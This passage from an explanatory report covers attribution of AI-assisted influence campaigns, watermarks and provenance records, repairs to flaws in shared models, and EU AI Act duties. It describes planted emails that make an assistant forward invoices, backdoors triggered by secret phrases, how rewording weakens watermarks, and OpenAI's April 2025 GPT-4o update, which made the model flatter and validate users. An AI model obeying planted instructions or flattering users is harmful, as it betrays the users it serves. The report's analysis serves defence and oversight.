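| Application to operator | Payments, network addresses, staff messages | Developer, payment companies, internet companies |
| Operator to sponsor | Contracts, bank transfers, orders, testimony | Banks, governments, insiders |

If the investigator is 90% sure of each of the five links, given the ones before it, the chance that the whole chain is right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Strong evidence about an account can therefore leave a lot of doubt about the sponsor.

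Investigators don't have to work in this order. A leaked contract may connect an operator to a sponsor before anyone knows which model the operator used. A log may also lead to the wrong person, since thieves use other people's keys and a provider often can't see who is behind a developer's account.

### Why a popular model is a poor clue

Knowing which model wrote a text helps only if few other candidates use that model. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

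new odds = old odds × P(text from X, if the suspect wrote it) / P(text from X, if someone else did)

Suppose the suspect is known to use model X and 2% of the other candidates use it. If the campaign's text came from X, the odds that the suspect is responsible are multiplied by 1/0.02 = 50. If 80% of the other candidates use X, those odds are multiplied by only 1/0.8 = 1.25. With 100 equally likely candidates, the chance that the suspect is responsible rises from 1% to about 34% in the first case, but only to about 1.2% in the second.

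This calculation assumes that the investigator knows the text came from X. Suppose instead that the investigator relies on a program that recognises 90% of texts from X and wrongly assigns 10% of other texts to it. The factor of 1.25 barely changes, but the factor of 50 falls to 0.9/(0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1), or about 7.8, because most apparent matches among other candidates are now mistakes.

Other clues also vary in strength. OpenAI's *Operation "Sponsored Discontent"* (2025) describes accounts that were active during business hours in mainland China, a pattern that fits hundreds of millions of people. Latin American news sites also published Spanish-language articles that the accounts had produced, and some of those sites linked the named author to a particular Chinese company. That link is much stronger evidence because it fits very few candidates.

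Investigators can't simply multiply the factors for every clue. Someone who writes prompts in Russian is also likely to work Moscow hours, so counting both clues in full would overstate the evidence. Operators can also remove some clues. *OpenAI blocked ChatGPT accounts linked to Russia for covert influence campaign*, a Ukrainian news report from August 2026, describes operators who wrote to ChatGPT in Russian, asked for English text and told it to remove signs of a Russian author. OpenAI could see that instruction even though readers saw only the cleaned text.

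### Watermarks

A text watermark is a pattern in the choice of words that readers don't notice but software can measure. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues proposed a well-known version in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model picks each token, software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then makes green tokens slightly more likely. Anyone with the key can detect the watermark by rebuilding the lists and counting the green tokens.

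If the lists are equally long, about half the tokens in ordinary text are green by chance. For a text with G green tokens out of T, the number of standard deviations above chance is

z = (G − T/2) / (√T / 2)

With 140 green tokens out of 200, z is 40/7.07, or about 5.7. Fewer than one in 100 million ordinary texts would score that high. With 7 green tokens out of 10, z is only 1.3, and about 17% of ordinary texts would score at least that high. Like the AI-text detectors described earlier, a watermark is therefore of little use for very short posts.

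Rewording weakens the pattern quickly. Each list depends on the previous token, so a token keeps its signal only if the token before it is also unchanged. If someone replaces half the tokens at random, about a quarter of the adjacent pairs remain intact. The expected number of green tokens then falls from 140 to 110, and about 9% of ordinary 200-token texts would reach that count. A screenshot does much less damage, because the words stay the same and software can read them from the picture.

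The watermark normally identifies the company that holds the key. The email assistant and the translation tool would produce the same mark because they run on the same model, so the investigator would still need logs to find the application. A provider could give each customer a separate key, but it would then have to test a text against every key. With a million customers, a 200-token text with 140 green tokens would have just under a 1% chance of also matching an innocent customer's key. A 100-token text with 70 green tokens would match the keys of about 39 innocent customers.

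Google has used a related watermark, SynthID, in text from its Gemini app since 2024. An operator who runs an open-weight model can switch off the software that adds such watermarks, so a missing watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text.

### Signed provenance records

A signed provenance record is a note attached to a file, usually a picture, video or recording, that describes how someone made it. Content Credentials, a standard backed by Adobe, Microsoft and others, works roughly like this:

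1. The program that makes the file calculates a hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. It adds a description, such as the name of the tool and the date, and signs the description and hash with a private key.
3. A viewer's software uses the matching public key to check the signature, then recalculates the hash to see whether the file has changed.

A valid provenance record identifies the holder of the signing key and usually the tool used. It may not identify the user, and it doesn't show that the content is true. Editing software can add its own signed entry for each change, but a screenshot creates a new file without the record. Text copied from a chat window usually has no record.

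Social platforms can also discard or ignore the records. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any indication that it wasn't real.

A campaign may also use several tools, which may mark their output differently or not at all. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes operators, probably in Russia, who used ChatGPT to write prompts for videos they apparently meant to make with other companies' models. A record on such a video could lead investigators to the company whose model made it, but the evidence about who planned it would be in OpenAI's logs.

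Signed records are more useful for proving that something is authentic than for tracing a forgery to its maker. If a newspaper signs all its photographs, readers have reason to doubt an unsigned picture that carries its name, but a propagandist has no reason to sign a forgery honestly.

### What OpenAI's logs revealed in October 2026

The Russian research centre used as a front and the seven invented Iranian journalists, both described earlier, are the most detailed recent examples of tracing a campaign to its operator from a provider's logs. OpenAI calls the Russian campaign Dark Clark, after "Mia Clark", the false name its operators used to run the centre.

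#### The Russian campaign

The operators wrote to ChatGPT mainly in Russian. They connected through VPNs, which hide a user's network address, because OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Using the name Mia Clark, the operators hired local researchers and paid their salaries. According to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026), OpenAI found more than 60 articles published through the centre, many with original research.

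Software that looks for AI-written text would have missed much of this campaign. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to an unidentified superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them use it to create campaign material. These reports gave OpenAI the operators' own description of the campaign. The logs of Chinese operators described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) also contained work reports.

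But the operators had reasons to exaggerate to their superior, so OpenAI had to compare their claims with public evidence. In one report, they claimed to have emailed schools in May 2026 in the name of Lima's regional education authority. The emails told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews.

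NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the Peruvian outlet Extra covered one such event. After a Polish report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who supported Bandera from entering. The press coverage confirms that an event took place, but not who asked for it. The schools' copies of the emails would be better evidence of who did.

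OpenAI found signs that the operators belonged to Politology, an organisation that reportedly continues the influence work of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, founder of the Wagner mercenary group. The operators had claimed credit for activities that others had linked to Politology, including a false story that Argentina's president had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. They had also repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and Wagner.

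Neither sign is strong evidence. The operators claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with, so they might have taken credit for Politology's work too. Their questions could have come from employees who wanted to know what outsiders had learned, but also from a rival. OpenAI did not conclude that Politology was responsible. Some later coverage was less careful. For example, BlackSeaNews' *OpenAI виявила російську кампанію штучного інтелекту, спрямовану на школи* reports that Politology ran the campaign.

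The next link, from Politology to a sponsor, is based on leaked documents. *Prigozhin's influence network taken over by the intelligence service* (Layan, Peruchon and Álvarez Jurado, 2026) reports that Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, oversees the network and finances it through two front companies. In 2024 the network opened an office in Bolivia, one of the countries Dark Clark targeted. This is good evidence that the SVR sponsors Politology, but it doesn't prove that the SVR sponsored Dark Clark, because the link between Dark Clark and Politology is still uncertain.

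#### The Iranian campaign

The operators of the Iranian accounts wrote to ChatGPT mainly in Persian and used VPNs. They used ChatGPT to polish articles and write the emails offering them to editors. The articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026.

OpenAI thought the activity fitted a commercial firm working for a client, but couldn't identify either one. "Iranian" therefore describes where the accounts appeared to originate. The evidence doesn't establish who paid, and any client could have been in another country.

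#### How far the campaigns reached

OpenAI rated both campaigns on the IO Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far an influence campaign spreads into public discussion.

| Activity | Rating | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Russian campaign | 5 | Peruvian and Polish press; a response from a member of the European Parliament |
| Iranian articles | 4 | Nearly 100 articles; one outlet had almost two million Facebook followers |
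| Iranian comments | 2 | Few likes, views or replies |

Dark Clark was the first level 5 campaign OpenAI had disrupted. NPR attributes the rating to the politician's public response, so a single reaction can greatly raise a campaign's score. The scale doesn't count readers or measure whether anyone changed their mind, and most of the outlet's two million followers may never have seen the articles.

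#### What outsiders can and can't check

OpenAI did not name the outlets that published the Iranian articles, but journalists found some of them. NPR identified the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, and cited NBC News' count of at least 21 articles in Middle East Monitor by four of the fake authors. Outsiders can therefore confirm much of what the campaign published.

Journalists and voters can't check OpenAI's conclusions because they can't examine the accounts' prompts and network addresses, or test how OpenAI grouped the accounts. OpenAI has shared information with the authorities, who may be able to investigate further.

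Providers could disclose more without publishing private conversations. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that Anthropic's September report, unlike similar reports from OpenAI, included technical indicators that security teams can look for on their own systems. But Anthropic did not publish overall figures for the misuse it detects.

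Provider reports also tend to cover operators who took risks. Olejnik argued in 2025 that covert campaigns can't safely depend on another company's servers, because the company may discover them. Dark Clark's operators relied on a provider's servers and lost their accounts. A more careful group could have avoided this risk by running an open-weight model on its own computer.

### Evidence from other companies and investigators

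In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a Russian agent had used Claude to write material meant to discredit the opposition in the Central African Republic. Executive Digest's *Oposição centro-africana pede investigação sobre operação russa com uso de IA* (2026) reports that an opposition group there then called for an investigation.

Outside investigators had already found a different kind of evidence about Russian operators in that country. In July, INPACT, a group that investigates Russian influence, published *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026), which describes two invoices for ordinary subscriptions that cost a little over €20 a month each. The invoices carried a Western name, but INPACT linked them to Artur Tevosyan, a leading Politology figure in the country.

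Such invoices help connect an account to an operator without relying on what a provider reports from its own logs, but they don't show what the subscriber asked the model to write. Anthropic could search its records for the account that paid the Claude invoice and compare that account's requests with the campaign's material, which an outsider with only the invoice could not do. Lautman adds that INPACT's investigation didn't establish any connection between the two subscriptions and Dark Clark.

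Another Russian campaign shows how little of an operation one provider may see. In August 2026 OpenAI traced a set of AI-generated social media posts to the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert centre in Israel. Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, reports that 34 of 36 sampled articles on the institute's website were copies, and that the site's text had not come from OpenAI's models. The institute also listed at least three current and former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations. The Council's own account, *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, reports that none of them had heard of the institute.

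Providers can fill some of these gaps by sharing information. After Anthropic exposed one influence campaign, OpenAI linked it to an operator whose accounts OpenAI had already banned. Public evidence can also support what a provider finds in its logs. In 2025 OpenAI saw far fewer image requests from a Russian campaign it calls Stop News, and the French agency VIGINUM had separately noticed a sharp fall in the campaign's use of AI-generated images.

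Much of the evidence about sponsors has come from leaks, which operators are trying to prevent. INPACT's *Breached* (2026) reports that Russia took drastic measures to secure its influence operations. INPACT learned this from another leak, so the measures have not stopped every leak.

### When the evidence is a private answer

The Russian and Iranian campaigns left articles, emails and fake identities that outsiders could examine. A slanted answer from an assistant may leave only a paragraph on one person's screen, and it may not have an operator behind it.

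Suppose the nurse asks her assistant about two hospital plans and it recommends the first for reasons that turn out to be false. Someone may have changed the assistant's instructions, its search may have found a propaganda page, its training data may have favoured one side, or the model may have made a mistake. The answer could be identical in all four cases, but different records would help tell them apart.

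| Possible cause | Records that would help | Who may have them |
|---|---|---|
| Edited system prompt | Dated copies of the prompt; who approved each change | Application developer |
| Planted instructions or polluted sources | The exact text that the model received from emails and web pages | Application developer; search service |
| Biased training | Training data; instructions to the people who rated answers; earlier versions of the model | Model provider |
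| Ordinary error | Model version and settings; answers to the same request run many times | Inference provider |

An investigator with the full request and the same version of the model could rerun the request under different conditions. They would first run the original request many times, since a single false answer may be chance. They would then remove the web pages, restore the previous system prompt, and ask the nurse's question alone, running each variation about as many times as an audit would need. If the slant disappears without a certain page, that page probably caused it. If the slant remains when the model receives only the question, the weights are the more likely cause.

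Finding out why a chatbot's answer changed doesn't show that anyone intended the change. A page from the Pravda network might have changed the answer even if its publisher had never thought about chatbots. A developer might have edited the prompt to make answers shorter and accidentally removed a sentence about balance. To show that someone meant to influence voters, investigators would need evidence such as messages between staff, payments or a written plan.

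The company with the best records may also be the suspect. As a partial safeguard, it can publish a hash of each new system prompt without revealing the prompt. If investigators later obtain the prompt, they can check whether anyone has altered it since the hash was published. A match wouldn't prove that the company used that prompt for every customer.

Keeping these records can conflict with the nurse's privacy, but a provider can keep the prompt's history, the model version and the addresses of public web pages without keeping her messages. Under zero data retention, she might have the only copy of the conversation. She could show an investigator what the assistant told her, but her copy might not include the web pages or hidden instructions that influenced the answer.

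## Who can fix a flaw in a shared model

When a product gives a bad answer or leaks data, the company that sells it may not control the part at fault. If a planted email makes the baker's assistant forward invoices, the baker will complain to the software firm that sold the assistant. That firm can remove the assistant's permission to send mail, but it can't retrain the model to resist such emails.

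| Who can make the repair | What they can change | Example | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Weights, training, filters on its own servers | Train the model to resist a new kind of planted instruction | Users of every product on the repaired version |
| Application developer | Permissions, connected data, how answers appear on screen | Stop the product from loading outside images | Users of that product |
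| Router or inference provider | Routing, logs, the software that runs the model | Stop sending requests to a breached company | Customers whose requests take that route |
| User's organisation | Its own settings, keys and connected apps | Cancel a leaked password | Its own staff and customers |

An application's developer can often fix a flaw quickly, but the fix covers only that application. When Microsoft closed a route through which Copilot could send data out, it protected only Copilot's users. Retraining the shared model reaches many more products, but it can't guarantee that the model will resist attacks.

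Developers cannot fix some flaws at all. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, warns about backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret phrase triggers. Someone who tampers with a model's training could add one, and a developer who doesn't know the phrase would probably never find it by testing. FINOS says customers of a hosted model are exposed to this tampering even if their own controls are strong. Those controls can still limit the damage, as they do with planted instructions.

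### From a report to a repair

Aim handled EchoLeak through coordinated disclosure, the usual process for software flaws, and withheld the details until Microsoft had fixed it. Microsoft was clearly the company to tell, because the attack depended on parts of Copilot that it controlled.

A researcher who finds a jailbreak in a small translation tool has to decide whether to report it to the tool's developer or the model's provider. One test is to send the same text to the model through the provider's API, without the tool's system prompt. If the jailbreak still works, the provider needs to know, since other products probably have the same weakness. If it works only in the tool, the tool's developer is the better contact.

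Deciding when to publish a flaw is also harder when many products share a model. Aim could describe EchoLeak once Microsoft had repaired one product. A text that breaks a shared model may work in hundreds of products whose developers don't know about it, so publishing the text helps attackers as well as defenders. The provider could warn its customers privately first, but a warning to thousands of companies is unlikely to stay secret.

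### How much time a central repair saves

The main argument for sharing a model is that the provider can protect every product at once. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 products have the same flaw and a repair is ready. If each developer has to install it, and half of those remaining do so every 30 days, 125 products will still be vulnerable after 90 days. The average wait is about 43 days, so the total exposure is about 43,000 product-days. A provider that repairs its own servers within a day cuts the total to at most 1,000 product-days.

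Central repair saves time only on installation, after someone has found the flaw and worked out a fix. Microsoft took about eight months to fix CoSnitch after Varonis reported it. If a repair takes 240 days to prepare, the average exposure is 241 days for the hosted model and 283 days for separate installation, so central repair reduces exposure by only 15%. It is therefore most valuable when the provider also responds quickly to reports.

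### Products that a repair misses or breaks

Some providers let developers stay on a fixed version of a model so that their products don't change unexpectedly. If 300 of 1,000 products built on a model stay on an old version and the provider repairs only the new one, those 300 remain vulnerable until their developers switch or the provider withdraws the old version. A filter on the provider's servers can protect both versions before then, if it detects the attack.

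Flaws are harder to fix in downloaded copies of a model. The maker of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but each company that runs the model has to install it, and the maker may not know who those companies are. Someone who wants to misuse the model can keep the old copy.

An update can also break a safeguard that worked with the earlier version. For example, the bakery assistant's developer might tell the model to write "APPROVAL NEEDED" above any email to a new address. The application looks for those exact words and asks the baker to confirm. If the updated model writes "Please approve" instead, the application finds no match and sends the email. The developer could avoid this by checking the address with ordinary code, which doesn't depend on the model's wording.

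Developers also have to repeat their security tests after each model update. If 500 varied attacks all fail against one version, the success rate of attacks of that kind is probably below 0.6%, but this result doesn't apply to the next version. Until the new tests are done, a developer has to choose between running the repaired model with untested safeguards and keeping the version with the flaw. Providers can make this choice easier by announcing updates early and keeping both versions available for a few weeks.

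Attackers can use shared updates too. WiredGov's *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem* (2026) describes the "Shai-Hulud" attack of 2025, in which attackers tampered with a handful of widely used software packages. Routine updates then carried the malicious code into as many as 25,000 projects. The projects' own defences helped little because their developers trusted the packages. A tampered update to a hosted model could spread the same way, without any developer installing it.

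### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update can do harm even when nobody has tampered with it. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT much more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the likely cause. In one stage of training, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

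| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 24–25 April | Released the update to ChatGPT users |
| 27 April | Concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the system prompt late that night |
| 28 April | Began restoring the earlier version |
| 29 April | Finished restoring it for free users, with paid users to follow |

The date for free users comes from a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. OpenAI changed the system prompt first because this quickly reduced much of the harm. Restoring the old model took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable during the switch.

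Five days is a short time to find and reverse a fault, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, which Longterm Wiki reproduces. Not all of them would have used the faulty version. If even one in ten did, it reached 50 million people.

OpenAI had tested the update on a small group of users before releasing it to everyone. The users seemed to like it, and the automated tests generally looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Trying an update on a small group first is a sensible precaution, but it helps only if the provider measures the harm the update might do. This trial partly measured whether users approved of the answers, which is what the new signal had trained the model to achieve.

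OpenAI didn't announce the update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even small updates, with their known limitations, and to treat behaviour problems as reasons to delay a release. Such notice would help developers know when to repeat their tests.

Willison (2025) notes that ChatGPT ran a custom version of GPT-4o, so products using other versions would not have received this update. The episode is therefore not a direct example of a fault spreading through many companies' products. If the same mistake had reached a version that many products used, each developer would have had to work out why its assistant had suddenly become so agreeable.

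### Using several models instead of one

A developer can reduce its dependence on one provider by using several models. Whether this makes the product safer depends on how the developer combines them. The table assumes three models and an attack that has an independent 10% chance of fooling each one.

| How the product uses the models | What the attacker must do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
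| All three check each email, and any one can block it | Fool all three | 0.1% |
| All three check each email, and the majority decides | Fool at least two | 2.8% |
| Each does a different job with access to the same mailbox | Fool any one | 27.1% |

The first arrangement is the safest against attacks, but it blocks more innocent emails. If each model wrongly blocks one in 1,000, the three together will block about three in 1,000. The third arrangement is worse than using one model, because the attacker can choose the weakest model.

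#### Can models trained on the same data fail separately?

The figures in the table depend on models failing independently, which real models often don't do. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask how far training can correct this when all the models learn from one dataset. For example, a person might apply to several banks, each with its own yes-or-no model. The paper studies the chance that every model gets the same applicant wrong, which it calls the conjunctive error.

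Missing data is one cause of shared errors. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group of good borrowers whose records look unusual. A dataset of 1,000 random people has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of including nobody from that group. Every bank's model may then reject the group's members, however many models the banks train. The dataset would need about 4,600 people to reduce that chance to 1%. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no training method can avoid this need for more data.

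The other cause is chance in training, such as the random order in which a model sees its examples. Training several models on the same data can help with this. The paper's method needs a training procedure with a property called pointwise replicability. If the procedure makes the same random choices but learns from a fresh dataset, it must give the same answer about any particular applicant with probability at least 1 − ρ.

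With such a procedure, the dataset has little influence on the answer, so most errors come from the random choices. The method therefore trains k models on one dataset with new random choices each time. If a single model gets an applicant wrong with probability q, and q is below one half, the chance that all k do is at most

(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

This limit holds with a probability of at least 1 − √ρ over the choice of dataset. With q at 5%, ρ at 1% and three models, the limit is 0.2³, or 0.8%, for at least 90% of possible datasets. Three models trained on separate datasets would all fail 0.05³ of the time, or about 0.01%. Because replicable training requires so much data, Cohen and colleagues consider separate datasets more practical unless a developer needs replicability for another reason.

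#### When the models share a foundation

The paper also considers models that developers fine-tune from the same foundation model. If q_B is the chance that a model fine-tuned from foundation model B fails, and the fine-tuning is otherwise independent, the chance that all k models fail is the average of q_Bᵏ over possible foundation models. If each model had a separate foundation, the chance would be the kth power of the average q_B, which is never larger than the average of q_Bᵏ.

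For example, on a certain input, nine out of ten foundation models might lead to an error 1% of the time and the tenth might lead to one 91% of the time, for an average of 10%. Three products built on separate models would all fail 0.1% of the time (0.1³). If they shared one model, they would all fail about 7.5% of the time, almost always because it was the model with the 91% error rate.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that running several models "provides false security unless backed by genuinely independent data streams." Their proofs cover yes-or-no answers with one correct result, and the paper leaves models that generate text to future work. The proofs also cover only errors that arise by chance, whereas an attacker searches for inputs that fool every model. The warning therefore applies to security at least as strongly as to lending, but a developer can't use the method's formula to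 calculate how safe three chatbots are. The distillation experiments described earlier support a similar warning about language models, since models that had learned from the same teacher took fewer attacks to break as a group.

#### The cost of extra suppliers

If all three models check each email, three companies may receive a copy, and any of them could leak it. The developer must also protect three sets of keys and retest three models after updates.

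For the bakery assistant, a simpler second check may work better. Ordinary code can block any invoice email to a new address until it is approved. This code doesn't share the model's weaknesses and sends no data to another supplier. A second model makes more sense for judging text that fixed rules can't handle, or as a backup when the first provider's service is down.

### What European law requires

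The European Union's AI Act divides duties between the companies that make models and those that build products on them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that providers of general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for foundation models, have particular responsibilities because many downstream systems may depend on them.

| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation for developers | Providers of general-purpose models, with an exception for open-source ones | Since August 2025 |
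| Security testing, protection and incident reports | Providers of models with systemic risk | Since August 2025 |
| Written agreement on information and technical access | Makers of high-risk systems and their suppliers | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

#### Documentation for developers

*Article 53*, as published by the European Commission, requires a provider to give developers enough information to understand what the model can and can't do and to meet their own legal duties. The provider must keep this information up to date but may protect its trade secrets. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

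*Annex XII*, also in the European Commission's text, lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, its release date, the size of its inputs and the origin of its training data. The list doesn't mention known security flaws or advance notice of updates. A developer could argue that a serious flaw counts as a limitation the provider must explain, but an explicit item would be clearer.

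#### Models with systemic risk

The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk, meaning those with very advanced capabilities or a comparable impact. *Article 51* presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can also place a smaller model in this class after considering its size, abilities and reach.

Of the criteria in Annex XIII, reach is the most closely related to the risk of sharing a model. Under the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Passing this number doesn't automatically put a model in the systemic-risk class, because reach is one criterion among several. The number is also a rough measure of dependence, since it counts a bakery the same as a company that sells a product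 to millions of people.

*Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of these models to test them against attacks, reduce systemic risks, and protect both the model and the machines it runs on. Providers must also report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models.

A voluntary code of practice, which providers can use to show that they comply, sets deadlines for these reports:

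- Two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, with reports kept for at least five years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.
- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to the law firm BCLP.
- Fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

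CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the code also calls for a risk assessment before a significant update. This requirement would cover some updates of the kind that went wrong in April 2025, though a provider that thinks a change is subtle may not class it as significant.

These reports go to the authorities. Article 55 doesn't require the provider to tell the developers who use the model, even though those developers may be the only ones who can switch off a dangerous tool. A developer who needs prompt warnings should therefore ask for them in its contract.

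#### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed most duties for high-risk systems, such as tools for hiring staff. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those in products such as medical devices.

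The delay doesn't cover general-purpose models. The law firm Cooley confirms that their providers' duties remained in force, and FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, says the AI Office has had full powers to investigate and enforce since 2 August 2026.

The Omnibus also strengthened some of the postponed duties. The maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model will have to agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs. If a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must disclose its known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly ruled out that use. Breaking either rule can lead to a fine. These duties come closer to what a developer needs for repairs than the list in Annex XII does. They would probably not help the firm behind the bakery assistant, because an ordinary email tool is unlikely to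 count as high-risk.

The AI Office now supervises most products whose maker also trained the model, as well as AI systems within the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect these companies, demand access to their systems and fine them. National authorities supervise most other products, including those that independent developers build on a rented model.

Incident reporting is also split between the companies that make applications and those that provide models. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) covers reports about high-risk systems but not those about models with systemic risk. If a flaw in a shared model caused serious harm through a hiring tool, the tool's maker and the model's provider might each have to report it. The authorities would then have to combine the two reports to learn whether other products were at risk.
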